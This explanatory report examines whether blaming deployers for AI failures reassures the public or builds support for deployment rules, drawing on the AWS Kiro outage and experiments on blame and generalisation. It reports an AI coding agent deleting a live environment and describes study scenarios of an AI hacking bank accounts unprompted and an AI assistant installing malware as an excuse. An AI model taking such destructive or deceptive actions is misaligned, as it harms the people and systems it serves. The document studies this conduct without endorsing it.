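# How blaming deployers for AI failures affects public and policy concern about AI risk

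## What it means to blame a deployer for an AI failure

When an AI system causes harm, people can trace the failure to the model, the company that built the system, the organisation that put it to use (the deployer), or the person giving it instructions. A deployer attribution places the main cause in how people set up, supervised or used the system, while a model attribution places it in what the model tends to do. The choice affects both who takes the blame for one accident and what people expect from the next. One view is that blaming deployers reassures people about AI models and lets failure come to seem normal. Another is that it builds support for rules on how organisations use AI.

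### The Kiro outage

In mid-December 2025, Cost Explorer, which Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers use to track their cloud spending, had a 13-hour interruption in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China. The Financial Times reported in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter, that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own AI coding agent, make changes to the system. Kiro can carry out actions as well as suggest code. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* relayed that Kiro's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the running setup.

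AWS normally requires a second person to approve changes to a live system. But it treated its AI tools as extensions of the engineers operating them, with the same permissions, and the engineers in this case did not need a second approval. The newspaper's sources also described an earlier incident involving another Amazon tool, Q Developer. A senior AWS employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

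Amazon replied the next day in a post on its website, writing that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* includes a shorter version, "user error, not AI error", and the company's remark that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence. Amazon said the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have run into the same problem. Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts. The company also disputed the other incident, with a spokesperson telling GeekWire that it took place elsewhere in Amazon, not in AWS.

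Amazon and the Financial Times' sources disagree less about the facts than the tone of their exchange suggests. Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that the agent had deleted the environment, according to TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap*. The sources agreed that the permissions were too broad, and this was part of their complaint. The two sides mostly disagree about which part of the story to call the cause.

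Critics disputed the word "coincidence". Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans* conceded that a person could have made the same error, but no person did. The Decoder pointed out that AWS made peer review mandatory for access to live systems only after the outage, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that one user slipped up. Some outside engineers, however, came close to Amazon's view. Kyler Middleton, a software engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that "AI or not, that likely shouldn't have that much access without peer review."

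In March 2026, Amazon issued a second public rebuttal after a run of outages on its retail site. According to press reports summarised by Fortune (2026), internal documents had at first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, but someone removed the reference before the meeting that was to discuss them. Amazon stated that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and that its cause was "unrelated to AI". In that incident, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool drew from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon's description relies on a narrow notion of cause, in which the engineer's decision to follow the advice counts but the advice itself does not.

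### Developer, deployer and user

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, divides responsibility for an AI agent among three main parties. The model developer builds the model and so broadly sets its capabilities and behaviour. The system deployer builds and runs the larger system around the model, which includes writing the model's standing instructions and connecting it to the tools it acts through. The user starts a particular session and gives the agent a goal.

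The EU AI Act draws a similar line in *Article 3*, which defines a deployer as any person or body using an AI system under its own authority, except for personal and non-professional purposes. The Act's term for the developer is "provider", which also covers a company that has someone else develop a system and then markets it under its own name. For explaining accidents, the useful distinction is between the developer, who builds the model or system, the deployer, who puts it to use and sets its permissions, safeguards and supervision, and the user, who tells it what to do in a given case.

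One organisation can be all of these. Amazon built Kiro, AWS deployed it on its own infrastructure, and an AWS engineer gave it the task. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, therefore lists AWS as both developer and deployer in *Incident 1442* (2026). The model inside the tool may come from another company. By August 2026, Kiro was running on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and several Chinese developers (Somarouthu, 2026, *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*). Amazon's statement on the outage does not identify the model Kiro was using in December.

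Here is the same outage in four versions, each with the remedy that goes most naturally with it.

| Main cause | What went wrong | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The model picked deletion of a live environment as its way of solving a problem | Train models against destructive actions and test for them before release |
| Developer | Amazon built an agent that could carry out a deletion whenever its operator's permissions allowed one | Build limits into the product, such as a forced confirmation before any deletion |
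| Deployer | AWS gave the agent an engineer's permissions and required no second approval | Narrow the permissions, require peer review, monitor what agents do |
| User | An engineer let the agent work on a live system without watching it | Training, closer attention, discipline |

None of these contradicts the others. Amazon's official version uses the bottom row's term, "user error", for a fault that belongs mostly in the row above, since setting up access controls is an organisation's job. An earlier version of the EU AI Act used "user" for the party under whose authority a system operates, which the final text calls a deployer (Yesiltuna, 2026). A lawyer who remembers that wording could read "user error" as an admission by AWS, but most newspaper readers will think of an individual engineer's mistake.

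When the developer and deployer are separate companies, blaming the deployer shifts blame from one company to the other, and the accused company has a reason to argue back. AWS was both, so nobody there was in that position. GeekWire noted that Amazon sells its agentic tools to customers, which made a story about outages caused by AI especially unwelcome. A lapse in access controls is also less damaging to admit than a product defect. In *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, Quinn (2026), a consultant who writes a newsletter about AWS, accused the company of defending its AI's reputation harder than its engineers' reputation. Quinn argued that Amazon credits AI when the tools work and blames people when they fail.

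Amazon's account is incomplete even as an explanation that blames the deployer. Engadget reported that the company's leadership had set a goal of 80% weekly use of Kiro and was tracking adoption closely. That pressure is also part of how the organisation used the system, and arguably a more important part than a single misconfigured role, though no report shows that it led to this outage.

### Cause, blame and the duty to fix

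The question "whose fault was it?" combines at least three others. The question of cause is which factors, if different, would have prevented the harm. The question of blame is who fell short of what others could reasonably expect of them. The practical question is who should have to put things right and prevent the harm from happening again.

Shavit and colleagues describe a user outside Japan who asks an AI assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant instead buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The developer could have made the model more reliable, the deployer could have required approval before purchases, and the user could have declined to give purchasing power to a tool known for mistakes. Even the airline could have required a human to confirm the sale. All four omissions helped cause the loss, so each party can blame the others. Few people would blame the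 airline, though it might be able to prevent such purchases at low cost. Shavit and colleagues argue that a key aim in allocating accountability is to create incentives that reduce harm as efficiently as possible. This can place the duty to prevent harm on a party with only a small share of the blame.

If the Financial Times' sources are right, the Kiro outage had several causes. It would not have happened if the agent had chosen a less drastic fix, and it probably would not have happened if the agent's permissions had been narrower or a colleague had reviewed the change. Blame is harder to assign because it depends on who knew what. Amazon's phrase "broader permissions than expected" leaves open whether the engineer knew how broad those permissions were. The senior employee's description of the outage as "entirely foreseeable" suggests that blame lies higher in the hierarchy, with whoever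 could have foreseen it and had the authority to change the rules.

Amazon's actions settled only the practical question. The company introduced mandatory peer review, which is a deployer's remedy, though The Stack noted that it did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the new rule covers access by agents. The remedy is little evidence about the other two questions, since a company may add a review step because it is cheap and quick, whatever the company believes about the model.

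### How a true explanation can mislead

Suppose an agent attempts a destructive change in a fraction *p* of its tasks, and the deployer's permissions and reviews let through a fraction *q* of those attempts. The rate of harm per task is then *p* × *q*. As a hypothetical example, if *p* is 1 in 10,000 and nothing blocks the attempts (*q* = 1), the deployer can expect one outage in 10,000 tasks. A peer review that catches 95% of the attempts reduces this to one in 200,000.

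"Misconfigured access controls" describes *q*. That explanation can be entirely correct, and the repair can work, without changing *p*. A listener who hears "not AI" and concludes that *p* must be close to zero is making an inference the explanation doesn't support. The mistake matters most at other companies that run the same agent with weaker checks. Such companies are not rare. TechTarget cites a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, a company that sells a code-scanning tool, in which 96% did not trust AI-generated code to be functionally correct and only 48% always checked it before committing it.

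Amazon also compared its AI tool with other tools, saying that the same issue could occur with manual work. That would be true even if agents deleted live environments a hundred times as often as engineers do. Judging the model's role requires comparing the two rates under equal permissions. Amazon told reporters that it had seen no evidence of mistakes being more common with AI tools, but its published statement gives no figures. If the rates turn out to be equal, then blaming the deployer rather than the model is justified and misleads nobody.

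Attributing a failure to the model has the opposite fault. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, runs an incident monitor whose entry *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026) has an AI-generated label attributing the outage to the system's "malfunction". The AI Incident Database's automatic classifier likewise lists "AI" as the main cause. Both labels are based on news coverage rather than an investigation. Someone who read only these labels would not learn about the missing second approval or the safeguards AWS added afterwards.

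### Two claims about concern

Whether people in fact draw the mistaken inference, and what they do next, is an empirical matter. The reassurance claim is that deployer attribution makes people think models are safe and so lowers concern about AI. It needs four premises:

1. The explanation shifts blame from the model to the deployer.
2. People who accept it conclude that the model worked properly, or at least that the incident is no evidence against it.
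3. They extend this to other models and other settings, so that the incident loses signal value, which is how much an accident seems to reveal about the chance of further or worse ones.
4. Expecting fewer or milder accidents, they worry less about AI.

The oversight claim is that deployer attribution directs concern towards rules for how AI is deployed, and builds support for them. It starts from the same place:

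1. The explanation shifts blame from the model to the deployer.
2. People who accept it conclude that the deployer was careless, and suspect that other deployers are too.
3. They doubt that deployers will improve unless someone makes them.
4. They support rules on permissions, human approval and supervision, which gives policymakers a reason to adopt such rules.

The shared premise cannot be taken for granted. Much of the coverage of the Kiro outage treated Amazon's explanation as an excuse, and people who reject an explanation have no reason to follow either chain of reasoning from it. Experiments on how people divide blame between humans and AI systems are directly relevant to this step. Blame is also not a fixed quantity, so a person can blame AWS more without blaming the model any less. In that case, the reassurance claim fails at its first premise, while the oversight claim needs only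 a small amendment because it requires only that people blame the deployer more.

How blaming the deployer affects concern about AI depends on what people generalise from. Someone who thinks the tool was fine may assume the same of AI tools in general. Someone else may fully accept that the deployer was at fault and become more alarmed, reasoning that if AWS, which both builds the agent and runs the cloud, could get the permissions wrong, a hospital or a local council will do worse.

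The oversight claim is weaker when blame shifts from the deployer to the user. If the public hears that one engineer had the wrong permissions, the obvious response is to correct those permissions, and Amazon had announced a fix by the time most people heard of the problem. Deployment rules can also come about without any public anger. Singapore's framework for AI agents dates from January 2026, the month before the Kiro story broke. According to Baker McKenzie (2026), the framework treats limits on an agent's tools and permissions as the primary defence against harmful actions, and asks organisations to allocate responsibilities across developers, deployers, operators and end users.

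Both claims can be true, because one concerns beliefs about models and the other concerns beliefs about deployers. A reader of the Kiro story might decide that the agent is sound and AWS was sloppy, and so favour compulsory peer review but see no need to test models before release. In a survey, this person would appear less worried about AI and more in favour of regulating it. The claims conflict only if support for deployment rules depends on fear of the models, so that people who stop fearing the agent also stop seeing why anyone should supervise it. Some people hope that a small failure will act as a warning shot, an incident that persuades people to act against a larger danger. For them, support for peer review at cloud companies may be misplaced, since it may not address that danger.

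## How people divide blame between humans and AI systems

Both claims assume that blaming a human takes blame off the machine, and psychologists have tested this assumption. They describe an accident to people, vary what the human and the machine did, and ask how much blame each deserves. The answers differ a good deal between experiments, mostly depending on who in the story did something wrong.

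### When the driver and the car both fail

Much of the evidence concerns cars that share control with a person. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and six colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments in which people read about a pedestrian's death. In each shared-control car, a primary driver steered while a secondary driver watched and was supposed to step in after an error. Either driver could be a human or a machine. Participants rated how blameworthy each driver was from 0 to 100. In the first three experiments they also rated how far each driver had caused the death, and the scores there combine the two ratings.

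In some of the stories, only the secondary driver made a mistake, swerving into the pedestrian after the primary driver had kept to a safe course. Participants blamed the driver who made the mistake, and whether that driver was a human or a machine hardly mattered. In Study 1, a machine that wrongly swerved had an estimated blame score of about 83, compared with about 19 for a machine that did nothing wrong.

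In the other stories both drivers failed. The primary driver stayed on course towards the pedestrian, and the secondary driver did not swerve away. Participants in Study 1 blamed the human about 17 points more than the machine. The machine's blame score was 68 when machines filled both roles, 57.2 when it drove with a human backup and 53.4 when it was the backup to a human, although its behaviour was identical in all these stories. Study 2 found the same pattern using a fully automated car for comparison. The machine scored 75.6 when it drove alone, 59.5 with a human backup and 48.5 as the backup to a human.

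The reassurance claim depends on this effect. Participants rated each driver on a separate scale, so they could have blamed the human without blaming the machine less, but they still blamed the machine less. The stories also resemble the Kiro outage, in which an agent took a destructive step and nobody was in place to stop it. However, the machine still received between 64% and 84% as much blame as it did without a human partner.

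The gap between human and machine was also smaller in later experiments. It was 17.5 points in Study 2 but 3.6 in Study 3, where the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five. Study 4 went back to plain errors, described in realistic newspaper articles, and the gap was 10.7 points. Study 5 repeated Study 4 with 2,000 people whom the polling firm YouGov had matched to the US population, and the gap was 2.6 points.

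Awad and Levine do not explain why the gap in Study 5 was so small. Study 5 used the same articles and questions as Study 4, so the materials cannot be the reason. Chance is also unlikely, since the 95% confidence intervals run from about 6 to 15 points in Study 4 and from about 1 to 4 in Study 5. The main change was in who took part. The earlier participants came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. In the two studies with plain errors that recorded age and education, their median age was 32 or 33 and over half had a degree. The YouGov sample used in Study 5 had a median age of 49, and 30% had a degree. The YouGov participants blamed the machine a little more than the Study 4 participants had (about 66 points against 61, for a primary driver) and the human a little less (about 69 against 72). Nobody has shown which difference between the samples matters.

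The direction of the result held up well, since 33 of 40 demographic groups in the YouGov sample blamed the human more. But the gap in that sample was very small, at 2.6 points on a 100-point scale, and a representative sample is a better guide to public opinion than Mechanical Turk. Studies 4 and 5 also left out the car driven only by machines, so they measure the gap between human and machine but not how much the human's presence lowered the machine's score.

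Awad and Levine warn that the public may under-react to faults in automated cars. If people see the driver as the problem, they may not put the pressure on politicians that usually leads to regulation, and juries may let manufacturers off too lightly. There is a precedent in the United States, where before the 1960s people blamed car crashes on negligent drivers, and manufacturers had little liability when a car's occupants were hurt. It took legislation to establish that manufacturers should design cars to limit injuries in a crash. Awad and Levine therefore prefer federal safety standards to standards that emerge from jury verdicts.

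They also point to the first fatal crash of a Tesla on Autopilot, in 2016. Rumours spread that the driver had been watching a Harry Potter film, but a later investigation found no evidence of this. The crash is consistent with the warning, but the experiments do not test the warning because they measured blame and causation, not support for regulation. The precedent is also ambiguous, since a long habit of blaming drivers may have delayed the design rules but did not prevent them.

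### Blame for crashes a driver could hardly avoid

In the shared-control stories, the human could have swerved. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, studied blame when the human has much less chance of preventing the harm. They told 250 people about a car that had driven itself for a long time without trouble, then met an unfamiliar situation and asked the driver to take over at once. The driver failed to, and the car crashed. Depending on the version participants read, the driver had been alert or had been distracted for seconds or minutes, either by choosing to use the entertainment system or because their mind had wandered.

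Participants held the driver most responsible, about 65 points more than the vehicle and 56 more than its manufacturer. They rated distracted drivers about 31 points less aware of the situation than alert ones, and less able to take control, but did not hold the vehicle or the manufacturer more responsible when the driver was distracted. Instead, they held distracted drivers about 10 points more responsible than alert ones. They held a driver whose mind had drifted to dinner no less responsible than one who had been looking for a podcast.

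Beckers and colleagues think it is unreasonable for the public to blame drivers who fail to take over when an automated driving system stops working. People are bad at watching a system that nearly always works, and they need time to work out what is happening when it stops. Manufacturers' terms of use nevertheless require drivers to be ready at any moment, a duty that people predictably fail to meet.

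Madeleine Clare Elish called this pattern the "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper on human–robot interaction. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) define the term as excessive responsibility placed on the nearest human operator. A car's crumple zone buckles in a collision to protect the people inside. In Elish's metaphor, the human operator absorbs the blame, which partly shields the technology and its supplier.

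The idea of a moral crumple zone applies more readily to users than to deployers, because the person closest to a failing agent is usually an employee whom the deployer assigned to work with it. Suppose a company has an employee approve every action an agent takes but gives them too little time to check. When something goes wrong, the company can blame the employee, who was in much the same position as the driver in the experiment. So a moral crumple zone can protect a careless deployer as well as a faulty model from blame.

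Not every experiment with cars finds that people blame the human more. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Franklin, Awad and Lagnado in which people blamed automated drivers more than human drivers in all the situations it covered. Awad also worked on the study that found more blame for the human, but that study looked at a human and a machine driving as a team, rather than comparing automated drivers with human ones.

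### When the AI chooses the harmful means

Outside driving, people can put more blame on an AI system than on its user. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave 50 people in the UK and the US a scenario in which a user, Henry Brown, asks a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly" and the AI decides on its own to hack hundreds of bank accounts. Participants rated the AI 80.4 out of 100 as a cause of the losses and the user 42.2. For blame, they rated the AI 78.4 and the user 45.

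A second study varied how much the AI decided for itself. When the user told it to break into the bank, the user scored higher as a cause than the AI (82 against 62.2), reversing the earlier order. When the user only asked for money and the AI chose the criminal method, the AI again scored higher. In another version, the AI also set the goal itself, seeking money to gain influence, but this made no measurable difference to the scores.

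A third study swapped the roles, so the AI made the request and a person did the hacking. The table compares its results with those from the matching versions of the second study.

| What happened | Cause: human | Cause: AI | Blame: human | Blame: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user tells the AI to hack a bank, and it does | 82.0 | 62.2 | 86.8 | 47.5 |
| A user asks for money, and the AI decides to hack a bank | 50.9 | 79.5 | 49.7 | 73.8 |
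| The AI tells a person to hack a bank, and the person does | 84.4 | 56.3 | 87.1 | 57.3 |
| The AI asks for money, and a person decides to hack a bank | 92.7 | 27.4 | 93.9 | 25.9 |

When the human and the AI both knowingly took part in the crime, participants blamed the human more, whether the human gave the order or carried it out. When only one of them chose the crime, participants blamed that one, but they still blamed people more than AIs for the same conduct. A person who decided to hack a bank received a blame score of 93.9, 20 points higher than an AI that made the same decision.

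The study closest to the question of deployers added a developer to the story. The AI again chose to hack, but the developer had skipped security tests that might have revealed the danger, and the user had gone grocery shopping while the AI worked. Participants rated the developer's blame at 82.2, the AI's at 68.5 and the user's at 36.4. The user's blame had been 49.7 in the earlier study, which had no developer. The user's rating as a cause also fell, from 50.9 to 38.1, while the AI's ratings did not fall significantly. Carro and Lagnado conclude that adding a human to the story changes how people judge the other humans but not how they judge the AI.

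If that is right, naming another culprit would reduce the blame on the user but not on the model, which is a problem for the reassurance claim. The evidence is thin, however. The experiment compared two separate groups of participants, and the drops in the user's scores were barely statistically significant, and only in the version where the AI chose the method. The AI's scores also fell, by five or six points, and the analysis found no reliable difference between its decline and the user's. The experiment does show that people can hold a negligent company highly responsible and still give the AI a lot of blame.

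Blame also depends on how a story describes the AI. In the last study, Carro and Lagnado divided the system into a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, participants rated the tool 78.4 as a cause, the model 68.7 and the user 25. The user's rating was about half what it had been when the AI was described as a single system. News reports often name an agent but not the model inside it, and these results suggest that the agent may draw some of the blame that would otherwise go to the model.

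### Where blame goes when the machine cannot hold it

A court cannot find an AI system at fault, because the law does not treat it as a person. In a November 2026 paper, Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 people in the United States to act as mock jurors, and introduced this rule partway through to see how they responded. The jurors first learned a simplified legal test of fault, which required that a party had acted without reasonable care, that the harm would probably not have happened otherwise, and that such harm was foreseeable. Each juror then read about two of four accidents involving generative AI and divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system.

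Of the 190 jurors who passed a comprehension check on both cases, 69 (36%) assigned the AI some fault in at least one. A quarter of individual verdicts did so. Most of these jurors never blamed the AI, even though it was on the list of parties they could blame. In those cases, an explanation that points to the deployer can't reduce the blame placed on the AI, because there was none.

Jurors blamed the AI most often in the two accidents that the deployer had helped cause. They blamed it in about 40% of verdicts when an author's confidential manuscript leaked, and in 37% when an AI system deleted business data. In the two accidents that the deployer had not helped cause, they blamed it in 16% and 10% of verdicts. If people excused the AI because the deployer was at fault, the pattern should be the opposite. This is only a hint, because the four stories differed in many other respects. But some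 jurors plainly blamed both the AI and the deployer. One gave the AI 35% of the fault for the deleted data but said that "it can only do that if the parameters from the deployer allow it to".

The researchers then told the jurors that an AI system cannot bear legal fault, and asked them to divide the blame again. Three jurors had given identical verdicts on the leaked manuscript, with 10% for the victim, 40% for the deployer, 35% for the user and 15% for the AI. They handled the AI's 15% quite differently:

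| Juror | Victim | Deployer | User | What happened to the AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P167 | 10% | 55% | 35% | The deployer took all of it |
| P099 | 12% | 47% | 41% | Everyone took some, in proportion to their existing fault |
| P033 | 25% | 30% | 45% | The victim and the user took all of it, and some of the deployer's |

Nguyen and colleagues call any part of the AI's fault that does not reach the deployer "blame leakage". If the AI's original share is *a* and the deployer's share rises by *d*, the leakage is *a* − *d*. For the jurors in the table, leakage was 0, 8 and 25 percentage points. In the last case, the deployer's share fell by 10 points, so *d* is negative. Allowing for rounding, blame leaked in 71 of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI (73%). It went to the user alone in 31, to the victim alone in 23 and to both in 17.

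That measure suits someone who thinks a company should answer for its AI as an employer answers for an employee. It is less suitable for finding out whether people changed their minds about the humans. P099, for example, kept the victim, deployer and user at the same shares relative to each other, and the numbers grew only because they had to add up to 100 without the AI. After such cases are excluded, leakage remained in 26 of 95 verdicts (27%). In these verdicts, jurors moved blame towards the user or victim in a way that this rescaling cannot explain, so removing the AI from the list does not by itself shift blame to the deployer.

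Jurors do not seem to have assigned blame based on who could pay. In a final round, they learned how the law would turn their percentages into money. For some, crossing a threshold, such as 50% fault for the victim, would sharply change what the victim could recover. Only 10 of these jurors' 258 verdicts crossed the threshold, compared with 3 of 131 from jurors whose rules had none. The statistical analysis showed a small overall shift in the victim's favour.

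### What reconciles the results

Most of these findings fit a pattern. When only one party has done something wrong, people blame that party, human or machine. Examples are the cars with one mistaken driver and the AI that turned a harmless request into a bank robbery. When both have done something wrong, people tend to blame the human more, and they blame the machine somewhat less than they would have if it had acted alone. This happened with the shared-control cars that missed the pedestrian and the AI that robbed a bank on its user's orders.

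An AI's autonomy affects whether people see a wrong as its own. Participants treated an AI that hacked a bank on command more like an instrument than an AI that did so unprompted, even though both broke the law. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see a human's compliance with such an order as a choice, because the human could refuse, but may assume that an AI has less freedom to deviate.

The grocery shopper, like the driver in the shared-control car, failed to supervise a machine, yet participants blamed the shopper much less than the AI. One likely reason is that everybody knows a driver must watch the road, while in the bank story only the developer said that users must supervise the AI. The AI's conduct was also worse, since it chose to commit a crime while the car failed to avoid a pedestrian. Participants could also blame a negligent developer. The experiment did not vary these factors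 separately, so their relative importance is unknown.

How people divide blame also depends on which parties they can choose from and how they have to answer. Most of the experiments used a separate scale for each party, so participants could blame everyone heavily. The mock jurors had to assign percentages that added up to 100, so blaming the deployer more meant blaming someone else less. A question like "was it the AI or the company?" is stricter still because people must choose one, which can make blame appear to shift even among people who would have blamed both.

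The effect of blaming the deployer therefore depends largely on whether the explanation implies that the model was also at fault. If a company admits that its agent did something destructive and that it had given the agent too much access, the model would keep most of its blame, provided the results for cars carry over. "User error, not AI error" implies that the model did nothing wrong. People who believe this have only one party left to blame, and the blame they assign to the model could fall towards the 19 points that participants gave a machine that had made no mistake. The denial would then reduce blame on the model more than the admission about access controls would.

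### From drivers to deploying organisations

Most of these experiments are about drivers or users, whereas a deployer is usually an organisation, and its mistake, such as badly chosen permissions, may come weeks before the harm. Nguyen and colleagues cite research by Valerie Hans (2000) in which jurors held corporations to a higher standard of conduct than individuals. If the public does the same, studies of drivers will underestimate how much blame a deployer attracts. The mock-jury experiment included a deployer but treated it and the developer as one company, so it cannot show how people would divide blame between them.

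In three studies reported in *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023), 1,153 participants rated the blame of an AI system, its developer and its "user" separately, from 0 to 6. The "user" was the organisation that deployed the system, either a firm screening job applicants or a hospital deciding which emergency patients were critical. Both the developer and the deployer received substantial blame. Blame rose most for the hospital when a patient died after the AI had classed the case as non-critical, and most for the developer when the AI gave a discriminatory reason for its decision, such as the patient being a woman. Lima and colleagues suspect that people blame developers for how the system reasons and deployers for whether and where it is used, because those are the things each party controls.

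Participants' written explanations of how much they blamed the AI offer the most direct evidence on the shared premise. Some people pointed to programming, saying for instance that the system only did what its developers had built it to do. They blamed the AI about one point less than others did and the developer half a point more. Other people pointed to use, saying that a human should have checked the decision or that the operator was responsible. They blamed the deployer about 0.4 points more and the developer about 0.4 points less, but their blame of the AI was no lower. On this evidence, people who think in terms of deployment do blame deployers more, as both claims require, but they don't blame the AI less.

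This evidence is limited because participants chose the explanations themselves, and someone who already blamed the hospital would naturally write about it. A proper test would give readers one of two explanations for the same failure, one blaming the deployer and the other blaming the model, and compare the two groups. None of the works discussed here did that. Lima and colleagues tried to change how autonomous the AI seemed by telling some participants that it had learned without explicit rules from its developer, but this had too little effect on participants' perceptions to be useful.

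Participants also rated how much of a duty each party had to make sure the AI's decisions were correct, which is close to asking who should put things right. In the hospital stories, they gave the heaviest duty to the hospital, as deployer (4.7 and 4.9 out of 6), followed by the developer (4.4 and 4.3) and the AI (3.3 both times). People can give the hospital the main responsibility for checking decisions and still blame the AI and its developer for a bad one.

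The best predictor of how much participants blamed the AI was whether they thought a machine could deserve blame. Lima and colleagues classified 174 comments as rejecting that idea, and the people who wrote them gave the AI almost no blame. Blame is therefore an imperfect measure for the reassurance claim, which is about whether people think models are safe. Someone who believes that software cannot be guilty will not blame the model under any explanation, but may still consider it dangerous.

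## Whether blaming a human makes other AI systems seem safe

The reassurance claim depends on what people expect from AI systems after a failure, as well as on whom they blame. For the claim to hold, people who accept that the deployer was at fault must also conclude that the incident is no evidence against the model, and then extend this conclusion to other AI systems. Psychologists have studied how far people generalise from one AI failure to the next, but rarely when the explanation blames the deployer. Probability theory helps determine how much such an explanation should change a reasonable person's mind.

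### Signal value

An accident's signal value is how much it seems to reveal about future accidents. The psychologist Paul Slovic illustrated this in *Perception of Risk* (1987) by comparing a train wreck with a small accident at a nuclear reactor. The wreck can kill many people but cause little disturbance beyond their families and friends, because people are familiar with railways and how they fail. The reactor accident can have huge social consequences if people see it as a sign that a catastrophe may follow. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania killed nobody at the time, but it led to stricter regulation, stronger public opposition and much higher costs for the nuclear industry.

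Slovic linked high signal value to hazards that people dread and hazards that seem new or poorly understood. An AI agent that deletes a running system is new, and few people understand why it would do so. "Misconfigured access controls" are familiar, like a train wreck, because engineers have been making and fixing that kind of mistake for decades. If the reassurance claim is right, deployer attribution probably works by moving the accident from an unfamiliar category to a familiar one, without anyone having to deny that it happened.

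### Generalising from one algorithm to another

When nobody blames a human for an AI failure, people readily generalise from it to other AI systems. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 studies of algorithms in government, with 3,724 participants in total. In the first, participants read about Tammy Dobbs, an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy whose state-funded home care fell from 56 hours a week to 32 after a recalculation. Half read that an algorithm had done the recalculation, and half that a person had. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely another algorithm (or another person) doing the same job in Kentucky was to make wrong calculations.

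Participants rated the second algorithm at 5.32 and the second person at 4.84. In a similar study with a nationally representative US sample, the ratings were 4.81 and 4.30, and in one with people who had trained or worked in technology, they were 5.30 and 4.78. Technical knowledge did not seem to make people generalise less. In a later study, participants also took a 16-question test on AI and algorithms, and those who scored well generalised as much as those who scored badly.

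Longoni and colleagues think the reason is that people see algorithms as outsiders that are all much the same. Participants agreed more strongly that algorithms doing this kind of work are alike (5.60 out of 7) than that people doing it are (4.46). This difference statistically accounted for about 70% of the gap in expected errors.

Study 3 tested the idea by telling some participants that states use different contractors, so their algorithms have very little in common. The expected error of the next algorithm fell from 5.28 to 4.64, which was no longer reliably different from the 4.45 for a person. One sentence of background therefore removed much of the failure's effect on expectations about other algorithms. But that sentence was about how similar the algorithms were, and didn't excuse the one that had failed. An explanation about access controls gives no information about similarity.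 The closest equivalent would be a company explaining that the fault was specific to its own version of a tool.

These studies compare a failed algorithm with a failed person, and none includes a group that read about no failure. An existing low opinion of algorithms could therefore explain some of the gap. Study 3 suggests this isn't the whole explanation, because a general dislike of algorithms should have persisted after participants learned that algorithms differ from one another.

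In *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025), participants read about an office assistant that was either an AI or a human. In one version, the assistant deliberately installed malicious software to use the damage as an excuse for falling behind. In the other, it installed ordinary software by the usual procedure. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely the assistant and others like it were to act immorally.

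In the first experiment, the rating for chatbot assistants in general was 2.74 after the ordinary behaviour and 3.93 after the misconduct. The rating for human assistants rose similarly, from 2.67 to 3.49. The second experiment named the assistant Ezal and asked about all AIs and all humans. One AI's misconduct raised the rating for AIs from 2.51 to 3.61, while one human's misconduct barely changed the rating for humans (4.05 and 4.15). The double standard in the title refers to how much opinions changed, since participants in the second experiment still thought AIs less likely than humans to act immorally, even after reading about the misconduct.

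Direct experience seems to have a similar effect. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes earlier research on a "one bad apple" effect, in which people who had used several prediction algorithms became less willing to use unrelated ones after one performed poorly.

There is therefore a real tendency that blaming the deployer could counteract, but how much is harder to tell, because Manoli and colleagues' story presented the harm as the AI's own intention, which is about as strongly as a story can blame the model. They did not include a version in which, for example, the IT department had given the assistant access it should never have had.

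### What changes when a person is involved

In Longoni and colleagues' Study 5, the effect disappeared when a person made the final decision, which appears to directly support the reassurance claim. Two groups read that an algorithm in Michigan had got most of its disability benefit calculations wrong. One group then rated the expected error of an Ohio algorithm that would make the final decision alone at 5.39. The other rated an Ohio algorithm that would make a first calculation before a person decided at 4.30. A third group read about a human failure in Michigan and rated a human in Ohio at 4.60.

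However, both groups that read about the Michigan algorithm read the same account of its failure. The only difference was whether the next system would have human oversight. The result shows that people expect a supervised algorithm to make fewer mistakes, but not that blaming the first failure on poor supervision would make an unsupervised algorithm seem safer. Testing that would require telling some participants that Michigan's staff had failed to check the algorithm's work, then asking them to judge an unsupervised algorithm in Ohio.

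Study 5 is more relevant to what companies do after an incident. When AWS explained its incident, it also announced mandatory peer review, which is a promise about the next system. If the public did feel reassured, that promise may have contributed more than blaming "user error".

Longoni and colleagues came closer to testing blame on a deployer in Study 7, in which 299 people read about wrongly calculated unemployment benefits. The story blamed an algorithm, a person or an organisation (a "brand"), and participants rated how likely another of the same kind was to make the same mistake. They rated this as more likely for another algorithm (5.14) than for another person (4.46) or another brand (4.21). Participants who read about the brand mostly assumed that people had made the decisions.

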